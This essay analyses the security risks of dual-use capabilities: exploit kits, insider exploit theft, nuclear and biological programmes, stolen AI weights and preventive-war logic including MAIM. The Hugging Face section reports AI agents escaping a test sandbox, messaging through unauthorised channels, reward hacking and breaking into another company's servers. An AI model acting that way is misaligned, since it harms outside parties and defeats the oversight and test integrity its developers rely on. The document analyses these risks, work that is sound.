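# Security risks of dual-use capabilities that spread before they can be controlled

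## Dual use, dispersal and two kinds of control

A dual-use capability is knowledge, material or a tool that can be used for both good and harm. The techniques that let a laboratory alter a microbe to make a vaccine could also help a hostile government make a weapon. A program that finds software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them. States and companies try to limit such capabilities to trustworthy users through law, secrecy, guarded buildings and selective access. This is hardest when a capability spreads to many parties before anyone has learned to control it, because some outsiders will want to steal it and others may fear it enough to try to destroy it.

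In arms control, "dual use" refers to civilian technology that also has military uses. The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) used the term more broadly, for technologies that can contribute to both human betterment and bioterrorism. An expert committee wrote the report after the anthrax letters of 2001, with small groups and individuals in mind as well as armies.

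A frozen sample, a computer file or a machine may carry part of a capability, but rarely all of it. The committee adopted a definition of technology that covers skills and ideas as well as products, including "the ability to exploit the concepts and tangibles in an effective way". Knowledge can spread without a weapon changing hands. After the Second World War, General Shiro Ishii, who had commanded Japan's biological warfare programme, traded its research data to the American occupation government for immunity from prosecution. Information from him later reached Camp Detrick, the centre of the US programme.

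Conversely, a thief may get the object but lack the skill or equipment to use it. The mathematical model of AI release decisions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) allows for this by separating the date an actor obtains a system from the date the actor can use it effectively.

### Dispersal

Dispersal is the number and variety of parties that hold a capability or could soon obtain it. Coruna, for example, is a kit of 23 exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws) for breaking into iPhones. Google's researchers first saw a surveillance company's customer using it in February 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. In July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians, and by December it was running on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Within a year, the kit had at least three holders with different aims.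 Google could not establish how it had spread, though its researchers suspected an active market in such tools. Google also reported that several commercial surveillance vendors and suspected state-backed groups were using another iPhone tool, DarkSword, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

A count of present holders leaves out the parties that are about to join them. Commey treats each actor's wait for a capability as random, with a constant rate λ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. An actor usually has several routes: building the capability independently, stealing it, picking up a leak, buying access through an intermediary, or using a competitor's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

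λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft alone would succeed at a rate of 0.3 a year and that a comparable foreign product would appear at a rate of 0.5. The combined rate is 0.8, which means an average wait of fifteen months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to two years. This calculation assumes the routes are independent, which is a weakness because one published breakthrough could speed up all of them, but it illustrates why closing a single route often delays the spread by less than its advocates hope.

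### Possession and effects

Control of possession is the ability to decide who holds a capability and to take it back. Control of effects is a holder's ability to make the capability do what they intend and nothing more. A party can have one without the other. The table applies this distinction to four cases, including an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download.

| Capability | Control of possession | Control of effects |
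|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Fairly strong: the material is scarce and hard to make | Fairly strong in routine use; accidents and fallout are the exceptions |
| Contagious pathogen | Weak: a small sample grows, and the skills are widespread | Weak: infection can spread beyond the target and back to the user |
| Stolen software exploit | Lost once someone copies it, though repairs to the software can make it useless | Fairly strong: the user largely chooses the targets |
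| Open-weight AI model | Given up at release, for good | Partial: useful on many tasks, with no guarantee that it stays within limits |

Uranium is the easiest case because fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, according to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025). The National Research Council's committee thought it "futile" to expect anyone to restrict pathogens physically in the same way. The effects of pathogens are no easier to control. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States because, he said, germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

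The Coruna exploit kit is a less familiar case because nobody can take it back, but its successive users could largely choose whom to target, whether a few people or anyone who visited a website. It also becomes less effective as phones are updated, since most and possibly all of the flaws it depends on now have fixes. An updated phone is largely safe from it. The developer of a downloaded AI model, by contrast, cannot issue a fix that disables the copies, and defenders can only fix the particular weaknesses that someone might use the model to find.

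*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, ranks AI as the worst case for arms control on all eight dimensions it compares. It rates AI's entry barriers as low, and it treats civilian and military research as inseparable in AI but partly separable in chemistry and biology. This seems exaggerated. The entry barrier is low for someone copying a finished model but far higher for someone training a leading model from scratch. Biology is also more like AI in this respect than the paper allows, since the 2004 committee held that nobody could draw the line between legitimate and prohibited biological research in advance or confirm it by remote observation.

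### Two classes of adversary, three events

How much it matters to lose control over who possesses a capability depends on who gains it. A sophisticated adversary is a state, large criminal group or well-funded rival that can steal, copy or build a capability despite restrictions. For an AI model, Commey lists the routes as theft, purchases through intermediaries, comparable foreign models, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). Restriction only delays such an adversary, and the length of the delay depends on which routes are available. An opportunistic adversary has few resources and uses only what is easy to get, so restriction may shut it out almost entirely.

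How long the delay lasts depends on whether the excluded party can find an adequate substitute, meaning another source of the capability that is good enough for their specific purpose. For example, a model that finds software flaws may be adequate for someone looking for flaws but not for someone who needs to run a whole intrusion.

The two classes describe means, which can pass from one actor to another. The mobile security company iVerify, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), described Coruna as spyware-grade capability that had passed from commercial surveillance vendors to states and finally to "mass-scale criminal operations". Those criminals could use what a sophisticated developer had built without being able to build it themselves.

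Dual-use capabilities can lead to theft, misuse or an attack on the holder. Theft is obtaining a capability without the holder's permission. Misuse is using it to cause harm, however it was obtained. In an attack on the holder, a rival tries to destroy, disable or delay the capability, and may not want to acquire it. Such an attack is preventive when it aims to stop the holder from gaining a capability that is not yet in usable form. Fear of a capability can lead to war. The 2004 committee named American and British concern about Iraq's reported biological and other weapons programmes as a primary reason for the military action of 2003.

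### Model weights and forms of access

Possessing an AI model means having its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers spend heavily on the computation for training, but the weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Securing the weights is therefore very important to developers.

Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can also admit only selected customers, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Mythos in 2026. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* described the launch as a gated release intended to keep the model away from people who would misuse it. Because of these controls, honest users may have to reveal sensitive material to the developer or may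 fail to qualify for access.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. Users can inspect the model, adapt it and run it in private, but they can also remove its safeguards. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will do this, while the safeguards may still deter casual misuse by people who do not know how to remove them or will not make the effort.

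### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment was supposed to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity.

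METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It also found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and took complete control of at least one server. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but didn't know whose system it was. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

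No person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some agents declined to take part. OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by means its designers did not intend, and partly to persistence on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident were among those 198. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, and many carried on because public documents described a stricter grading system than the one OpenAI was using.

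CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) as of security. The behaviour had first appeared in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

These results may not generalise to ordinary use, because OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections that surround its public products. When its researchers later restored ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings are the company's own and were made with hindsight.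 Even if accurate, they are only partly reassuring, because they suggest that much of OpenAI's control of effects depends on safeguards around the model, which a thief who copied the weights would not get.

In July, OpenAI had the research model's weights, which it later quarantined, but it did not control what the model did. The Coruna kit, by contrast, spread until no one could control who had it, but it kept working for whoever obtained it.

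The aftermath also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack records from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Hugging Face added that this was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. This is only one case, but it shows that the same request can be dangerous or protective depending on who makes it.

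### The puzzle

The security of unreleased models is a current concern. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes the risk that an insider passes weights to a foreign government, or that outsiders break in, alongside the risk that the models themselves go beyond their instructions. It may seem odd at first that anyone would steal or attack a capability its developer cannot control. Anyone who had copied OpenAI's research model that July would have acquired software that OpenAI itself could not keep inside a test, and a rival might reasonably have left OpenAI to suffer the consequences.

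Biological weapons had already raised the question of why anyone would steal or attack something that its own makers cannot yet control. Nixon treated their uncontrollable effects as a reason to give them up, and the National Research Council's committee identified another American motive, the fear that others would copy the easily duplicated technology the US programme was pioneering. Uncontrollable effects did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then built the largest biological weapons complex in history, where more than 60,000 people worked by the early 1990s.

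## Why steal a capability that nobody can yet control

The Soviet Union had taken a similar gamble on nuclear weapons a generation earlier. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb he was helping to design. The first nuclear test was still six weeks away, and the bomb might not have worked. But sending a courier cost almost nothing compared with the Manhattan Project, and if the bomb did work, Stalin would badly want one.

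The case for stealing something so immature has four premises:

- The capability may become very valuable, however unreliable it is today.
- Copying it costs far less than building it.
- The thief expects to gain control of its effects later, or does not need to, and bears little of the harm if something goes wrong.
- As more parties come to hold the capability, there are more places to steal it from.

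### The thief's test

Most of this argument fits into one inequality. Theft pays when

s[uV − (1 − u)L] > c

Here s is the chance that the theft succeeds, and u is the chance that the thief can eventually make the capability work as intended. V is what a working capability is worth to the thief, L is the thief's loss if it goes wrong, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of punishment. The part in brackets is the average worth of a stolen copy.

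In an invented example, a thief has a 20% chance of stealing a capability (s = 0.2), and a stolen copy has a 30% chance of working (u = 0.3). The thief gains 1,000 if the copy works (V), loses 100 if it doesn't (L), and the attempt costs 20 (c). A stolen copy is worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 100 = 230 on average, so a 20% chance of getting one is worth 46. That is more than the attempt costs, so the thief should try, even though there is only a 6% chance that the theft succeeds and the capability then works.

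Now suppose a free equivalent is about to appear. V counts only what the stolen copy adds to the thief's next best option, so it might fall to 100. The attempt is then worth −8 before any costs, and the thief should not try. An adequate substitute can therefore protect a secret better than security measures do, although it also gives everyone the capability.

| Change to the example | Worth of the attempt | Worth a cost of 20? |
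|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | Yes |
| A free equivalent is near, so V = 100 | −8 | No |
| Control is less likely, so u = 0.2 | 24 | Yes, barely |
| The thief can shelve a copy that misbehaves, so L = 0 | 60 | Yes |
| The thief bears the whole world's loss, so L = 2,000 | −220 | No |

Harm to other people barely affects the thief's decision. Suppose a failure would cause 2,000 units of harm, 100 of which would fall on the thief. The thief counts the 100 and ignores the other 1,900. The thief's share would have to reach about 286, or a seventh of the total, before the theft stopped being worthwhile. With the other numbers unchanged, the theft is also worthwhile to the thief if the chance of controlling the capability is as low as about 18%.

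The test is crude because it assumes the thief cares only about average outcomes, whereas a government may be so afraid of falling behind a rival that it accepts bad odds. It also treats s and u as known, but each thief has to guess them. If ten rivals guess separately, the one most likely to attempt the theft is one that has overestimated its chance of controlling the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the general problem that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member's mistake can decide the matter for everyone.

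### Stealing early: the centrifuge designs

In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. Urenco was still running pilot plants and comparing designs for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan's employer had him translate German documents about one of the newer centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts.

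Pakistan could not use any of this at the time because it had no enrichment plant. By its own account it first enriched uranium in 1978, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, four months after Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

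In the test's terms, Pakistan could accept a low u in 1975 because it had years to raise it. V stayed high throughout because no supplier would openly sell Pakistan an enrichment plant for a weapons programme, and Pakistan had no adequate substitute. Little of the harm from the later sales fell on Khan or Pakistan. The sales also gave the technology to new holders that neither Urenco nor its three governments had chosen.

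### Stealing to sell: the Trenchant case

Some thieves steal a capability to sell it rather than use it. Peter Williams, a former employee of Australia's signals intelligence agency, became a senior manager at an American defence contractor that made exploits for the US government and selected allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The department did not name the contractor, but Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identified it as Trenchant, a subsidiary of L3Harris.

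Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets on 29 October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison on 24 February 2026. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had legitimate access. He copied files in Washington and Sydney to a portable drive, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them encrypted to the broker. These details come from the court records and interviews covered in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, usually because the maker does not know about it.

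Williams's first contract, in 2022, was worth about $240,000, and one in December 2023 promised $2 million. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It opened an inquiry and chose Williams, its new general manager, to oversee the investigator. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, apart from one former employee's improper use of the internet. The company fired one of Williams's subordinates. In June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts, Williams signed another contract, for $500,000.

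For a seller, V is the price and L is close to zero, because any misuse harms somebody else. The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, and court records show upfront payments of more than $1.3 million. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million, which matches his own estimate for just two of the eight tools. But in May 2026, Zero Day reported, a judge set restitution to Trenchant and L3Harris at $10 million, on top of $1.3 million already due. Even $10 million is more than double what the contracts promised him, and neither the loss figure nor the restitution includes harm to the people whose devices the tools could open.

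Much less is public about who used the tools afterwards. When the US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, it alleged that the company had sold the stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user", as Weslan Hansen of the news site MeriTalk reported. The Treasury did not name the user. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he then sold at least one more tool. In the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the US attorney Jeanine Pirro claimed that the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", but the announcement gives no example.

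Williams's sales may be connected to the Coruna iPhone exploit kit. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) repeated their account but treated the idea that Williams's sales explain the leak as speculation. The dates are compatible, since he was selling tools from 2022 to 2025 and Google first saw Coruna in February 2025. But no public document shows that Coruna was among the eight components.

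Coruna kept spreading, regardless of who lost it. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026), a report for the advertising security company Confiant, describes an operation that bought online advertisements leading to iPhone exploits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. The operators had not written the exploits, which could infect a vulnerable phone when its user opened the page behind an advertisement. The report links more than 480 advertising domains to the operation between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries.

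Williams's lawyer argued that he had sold only the products he thought least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would resell them to the Russian government. Even if both points are true, he could not control what the broker did with the files once he had sent them.

### More holders, more places to steal from

Suppose that n parties hold a capability and that each has the same independent chance p of losing it to a thief. The chance of at least one theft is

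1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one theft is 5% for one holder, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the annual risk for each holder, ten holders have only about a 21% chance of going three years without a theft.

Holders are rarely equally careful, and a thief can choose among them. If ten holders each have a 2% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 18%. If one careless holder's risk were 20% instead, that chance would rise to 33%. Holders are also not fully independent, because they may share a contractor or run the same flawed software, in which case one break-in can expose several of them.

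The number of holders, n, is also easy to undercount. Trenchant sold to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A tool sold to one agency in each country would have at least six holders, including Trenchant. If the chance of theft from each of the six were 5%, the chance of at least one theft would be 26.5%. Every theft adds another holder, who may guard the capability less carefully than its maker did or, like Operation Zero, may be in business to sell it.

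Even very secretive organisations can lose control of a capability. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software and reportedly kept it for more than five years. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it. A month later, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Nobody has publicly established how the group got it.

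Many organisations had not installed the fix. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June NotPetya, which the same governments attributed to the Russian military, combined EternalBlue with other methods to wipe computers in Ukraine and then around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. Within eleven weeks of the leak, two states that had not built the exploit had used it on a larger scale than its maker was ever known to have done.

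A holder can also give a tool away by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese-linked group had used variants of NSA-linked tools in March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers' release. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traces of an American attack, and physical security would not have prevented that kind of copying.

### "Nobody but us"

Governments that keep software flaws secret sometimes justify the secrecy by saying that no one else is likely to find the flaws or be able to use them. American officials call this idea "nobody but us". If it were true, outsiders could get an exploit for such a flaw only by stealing it, and good security would be enough to stop them. Two studies tested part of this belief in 2017, and their results differ by a factor of about three.

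In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 exploits from a private collection. They estimated that after one year, outsiders would have found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years before public disclosure. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year.

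The gap comes largely from what each team could count. Ablon and Bogart started from flaws that skilled attackers had chosen to keep, which are probably harder to find than most, and they could not see discoveries that other attackers kept secret. Their rate therefore probably underestimates how often rivals hold the same flaw. Herr and his colleagues counted flaws reported for repair, many of them in products that large numbers of researchers were searching to earn rewards. Their rate may be too high for an obscure flaw in a less popular product.

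Even the lower rate is a problem for an agency that stockpiles flaws. If it holds ten and outsiders find each independently at 5.7% a year, the chance that they find at least one within the year is 44%. At 15% a year, the chance is 80%. The "nobody but us" assumption may be reasonable for one flaw over a few months, but it is a poor one for a collection that an agency intends to keep for years.

It holds up better for a complete tool than for a single flaw. Coruna's attacks chain several exploits, one to run code in the phone's browser and others to escape the browser's restrictions and take over the operating system. If an attack needed five particular flaws, and an outsider had a 15% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five would be less than one in ten thousand. A rival could assemble a different chain, but theft still matters a great deal for tools like this because Williams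 could copy in one download what a rival would have to find piece by piece.

Both studies are now almost ten years old, and people did most of the searching they describe. In August 2025, at the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems using AI found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 others, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A month earlier, Google had said that its AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about and might soon have used. Google's intelligence analysts had given the agent clues, so this was not a blind rediscovery, but the agent still helped defenders find the flaw.

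AI probably raises rediscovery rates. It makes searching cheaper, so more people can search more code, and people who run the same model on the same program are likely to get overlapping results. Nobody can simply scale up the 2017 percentages to allow for this, but an agency that relied on them today would probably overestimate how long its secrets would last. As the expected life of an exploit shortens, a single stolen exploit becomes less valuable to a thief, and a model that can keep finding new ones becomes a better target.

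### Unreleased AI models as the prize

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that American companies' unreleased models are the most important target for Chinese espionage. These include products still being tested and specialised models that help with AI research. The author expects a stolen model to strengthen Chinese military and cyber operations and to speed up the development of China's own models. Chinese developers could also use distillation to transfer its abilities to smaller, cheaper models, and so get around American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

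The thief's test supports much of this. No public product matches an unreleased model, so V is high. V starts to fall when the developer releases the model or when competitors and open-weight developers catch up. The article put China's lag at seven to ten months when it appeared, and a stolen model would stay ahead of the thief's own for roughly that long at most. A thief therefore has good reason to steal the model early, when the developer has had the least time to test it and learn to control it.

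A model can also be worth stealing because it helps design its successor. It can be useful for this even if it is unfit for public release, because the thief's engineers can check its suggestions before using them, and only some of those suggestions need to be good.

The article's argument that unreleased models are worth stealing is mostly about motive, and the article is less persuasive on how likely such a theft is. It cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging and a 2024 prosecution of a former Google employee, but presents neither as a theft of model weights. It also reports that some experts think no commercial product or practice can defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. If they are right, s is well above zero, though the article gives no number.

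### Does a thief need the maker's skill?

One objection is that stolen designs are useless without tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a strong case that such knowledge is important. The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to build a bomb than the Manhattan Project had, although the Soviets had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb and some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union first exploded one in 1949, and Britain in 1952.

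Khan's customers had similar trouble. Iran got its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and announced its first low-enriched uranium in 2006, although it had suspended enrichment for part of that time under diplomatic pressure. Libya began buying centrifuges and parts in 1997. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, it had only small test installations and had enriched no uranium. Centrifuges have to spin at enormous speed without breaking, and having the drawings is far from enough to build and run them.

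Pakistan, though, had stolen from the same source and succeeded. It had Khan, who had worked with the machines' makers, and his list of suppliers. The need for tacit knowledge seems to delay a determined state more often than it stops one, and the delay is shorter when the thief is an insider. The person who takes the material may also be someone who already has the skill. The FBI concluded, for example, that an American government scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

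A buyer can also pay for the missing skill. Operation Zero's contracts with Williams for the stolen code included support after the sale, which in effect gave the broker access to some of Trenchant's expertise. In one case, the support was for at least three months at $10,000 a month. Support mattered because a routine software update can stop an exploit from working.

Software needs less of this help than centrifuges do. Google found that Coruna's code came with extensive documentation in fluent English and with reusable modules. The criminals who got it last added their own program for stealing cryptocurrency, with messages in Chinese and comments that an AI model may have written. They could run the expensive attack tool even though they were less careful than the people who had built it. In one instance they deployed the debugging version, which left the exploits unobscured and exposed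 their internal names to Google's researchers.

Stolen model weights are probably closer to Coruna than to a centrifuge in how easily a thief could use them. Running a large model takes suitable chips, engineers and software, and an unreleased model may also depend on internal tools that the thief did not take. But many companies already run large open-weight models, so much of the necessary knowledge is public, and the expensive work has already gone into the weights. These requirements would stop an opportunistic thief more reliably than a state with its own AI industry.

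### Will a thief fear what it cannot control?

The other objection, that a sensible thief will leave a dangerous capability alone, is sometimes right. In the worked example, raising L from 100 to 300 reduces the value of the attempt to 18, which is less than its cost. Fear is most likely to deter a thief when the capability is likely to harm the thief too, as a contagious pathogen might.

The record of stolen exploits suggests that many people who use them accept poor control when most of the harm falls on others. WannaCry's makers lost control of the attack within hours, when a British researcher registered a web address he had found in the code and unknowingly stopped most of the spread. NotPetya, which Russia's military released, also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, but the harm to Russia was a small part of the worldwide damage.

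Someone who stole an AI model like the one in OpenAI's July 2026 test would face a more direct risk. Its agents might break into the thief's own systems, with none of OpenAI's safeguards to restrain them. This is the best version of the objection, and it should make a thief cautious about running the model, but it is a weaker reason not to take the files. Stored weights do nothing until someone runs them, so a thief can keep them offline, study them and wait for better methods of control, some of which the original developer's researchers may publish.

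Fear can even encourage theft. The test treats not stealing as a safe choice worth zero, but it isn't safe for a government whose rival already holds a dangerous capability. That government faces the risk of an accident or an attack whether or not it steals, so L should count only the extra danger from its own copy. It can weigh that danger against the chance to learn what the rival has and how to defend against it. In June 1945, for example, the American bomb was weeks from its first test whether or not Fuchs's description reached Moscow.

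## Why attack a rival's capability before it matures

A government that fears a rival's unfinished capability can also try to destroy it. In 1963 the Kennedy administration expected China to build a nuclear bomb soon and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action to prevent that, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

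The usual explanation in political science for such an attack is that a settlement depends on a promise, which the side gaining strength will later have no reason to keep. The other side may therefore consider attacking even when almost any settlement would leave both better off than fighting. This was the situation in 1964, when China had no bomb to use and a war would have done both sides great harm.

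### A promise the rising side will not keep

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states can understand each other's strength and motives perfectly and still fight. No authority above them can enforce a deal, so a deal fails if either side would later gain by breaking it. He called this a commitment problem. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, is behind several kinds of war, including preventive war.

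Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100 a year for two years. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year. The winner takes all 200, and each side loses 20 by fighting. War now is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to the rising one. Both would do better with a peaceful deal that gave them 140 and 60, because it avoids the losses from fighting.

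But the declining state can receive at most 100 this year, so the deal requires the rising state to hand over another 40 next year. By then the declining state would have only a 10% chance of winning a war. Fighting would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to it, so it could not credibly threaten to fight, and the rising state could keep the 40. Because the declining state expects this, it attacks now, which is worth 120 to it, rather than accept peace, which is worth 100.

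If the shift in power were smaller and the declining state still had a 50% chance of winning next year, its threat to fight would be worth 30 and peace could bring it as much as 130, so it would have no reason to attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would like the rising state to be able to give a guarantee, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant.

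Rivals have a reason to attack early when an immature capability could become very powerful. Its owner cannot yet use it for defense, but may be impossible to resist once it matures.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation separates two motives for striking first. A pre-emptive attacker expects the enemy to attack and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker would rather fight sooner than later. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not.

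Fearon illustrated pre-emption with two gunslingers. Both prefer a quiet life to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. In the case of two states, let p₁ be one state's chance of winning if it strikes first and p₂ its chance if it strikes second. If c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war, as shares of what they are fighting over, no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack when

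p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, the 30-point advantage exceeds the combined losses of 20 points, and no deal would keep both sides from attacking. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thought they more likely cause war by shrinking the range of deals that both sides would respect.

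The preventive and pre-emptive motives can reinforce each other. A state that expects a preventive attack on its laboratories has a reason to strike first, even if neither side initially wanted a war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, applied similar reasoning to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They predicted that states would sabotage any rival's project that seemed likely to produce it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear rivals deter each other by threatening to retaliate.

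Their argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence project threatens rival states whether it succeeds or fails. If its owner controls the AI, the owner may dominate them. If the owner loses control, the AI may endanger everyone.
2. Rivals will notice the project in time to act.
3. They can sabotage it and will be willing to do so, first with cyberattacks and later, if necessary, with physical attacks.
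4. The state behind the project will slow down or negotiate rather than keep racing under attack.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a policy. It proposes that states agree on what would provoke sabotage, inspect one another's data centres and keep them away from cities, so that sabotage would be less likely to start a war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimated how likely the prediction was to hold, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance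 of all three. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but even if each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all three would be only about 50%.

### Domination or loss of control

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They defended MAIM's first premise by pointing to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

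Fearon returned to the subject in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and concluded that reaching advanced AI first was unlikely to bring the kind of military advantage that justifies a preventive attack. Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion by far richer countries. To remove that protection, an AI-enabled attacker would have to disable every weapon on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. The defender could make this harder by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance.

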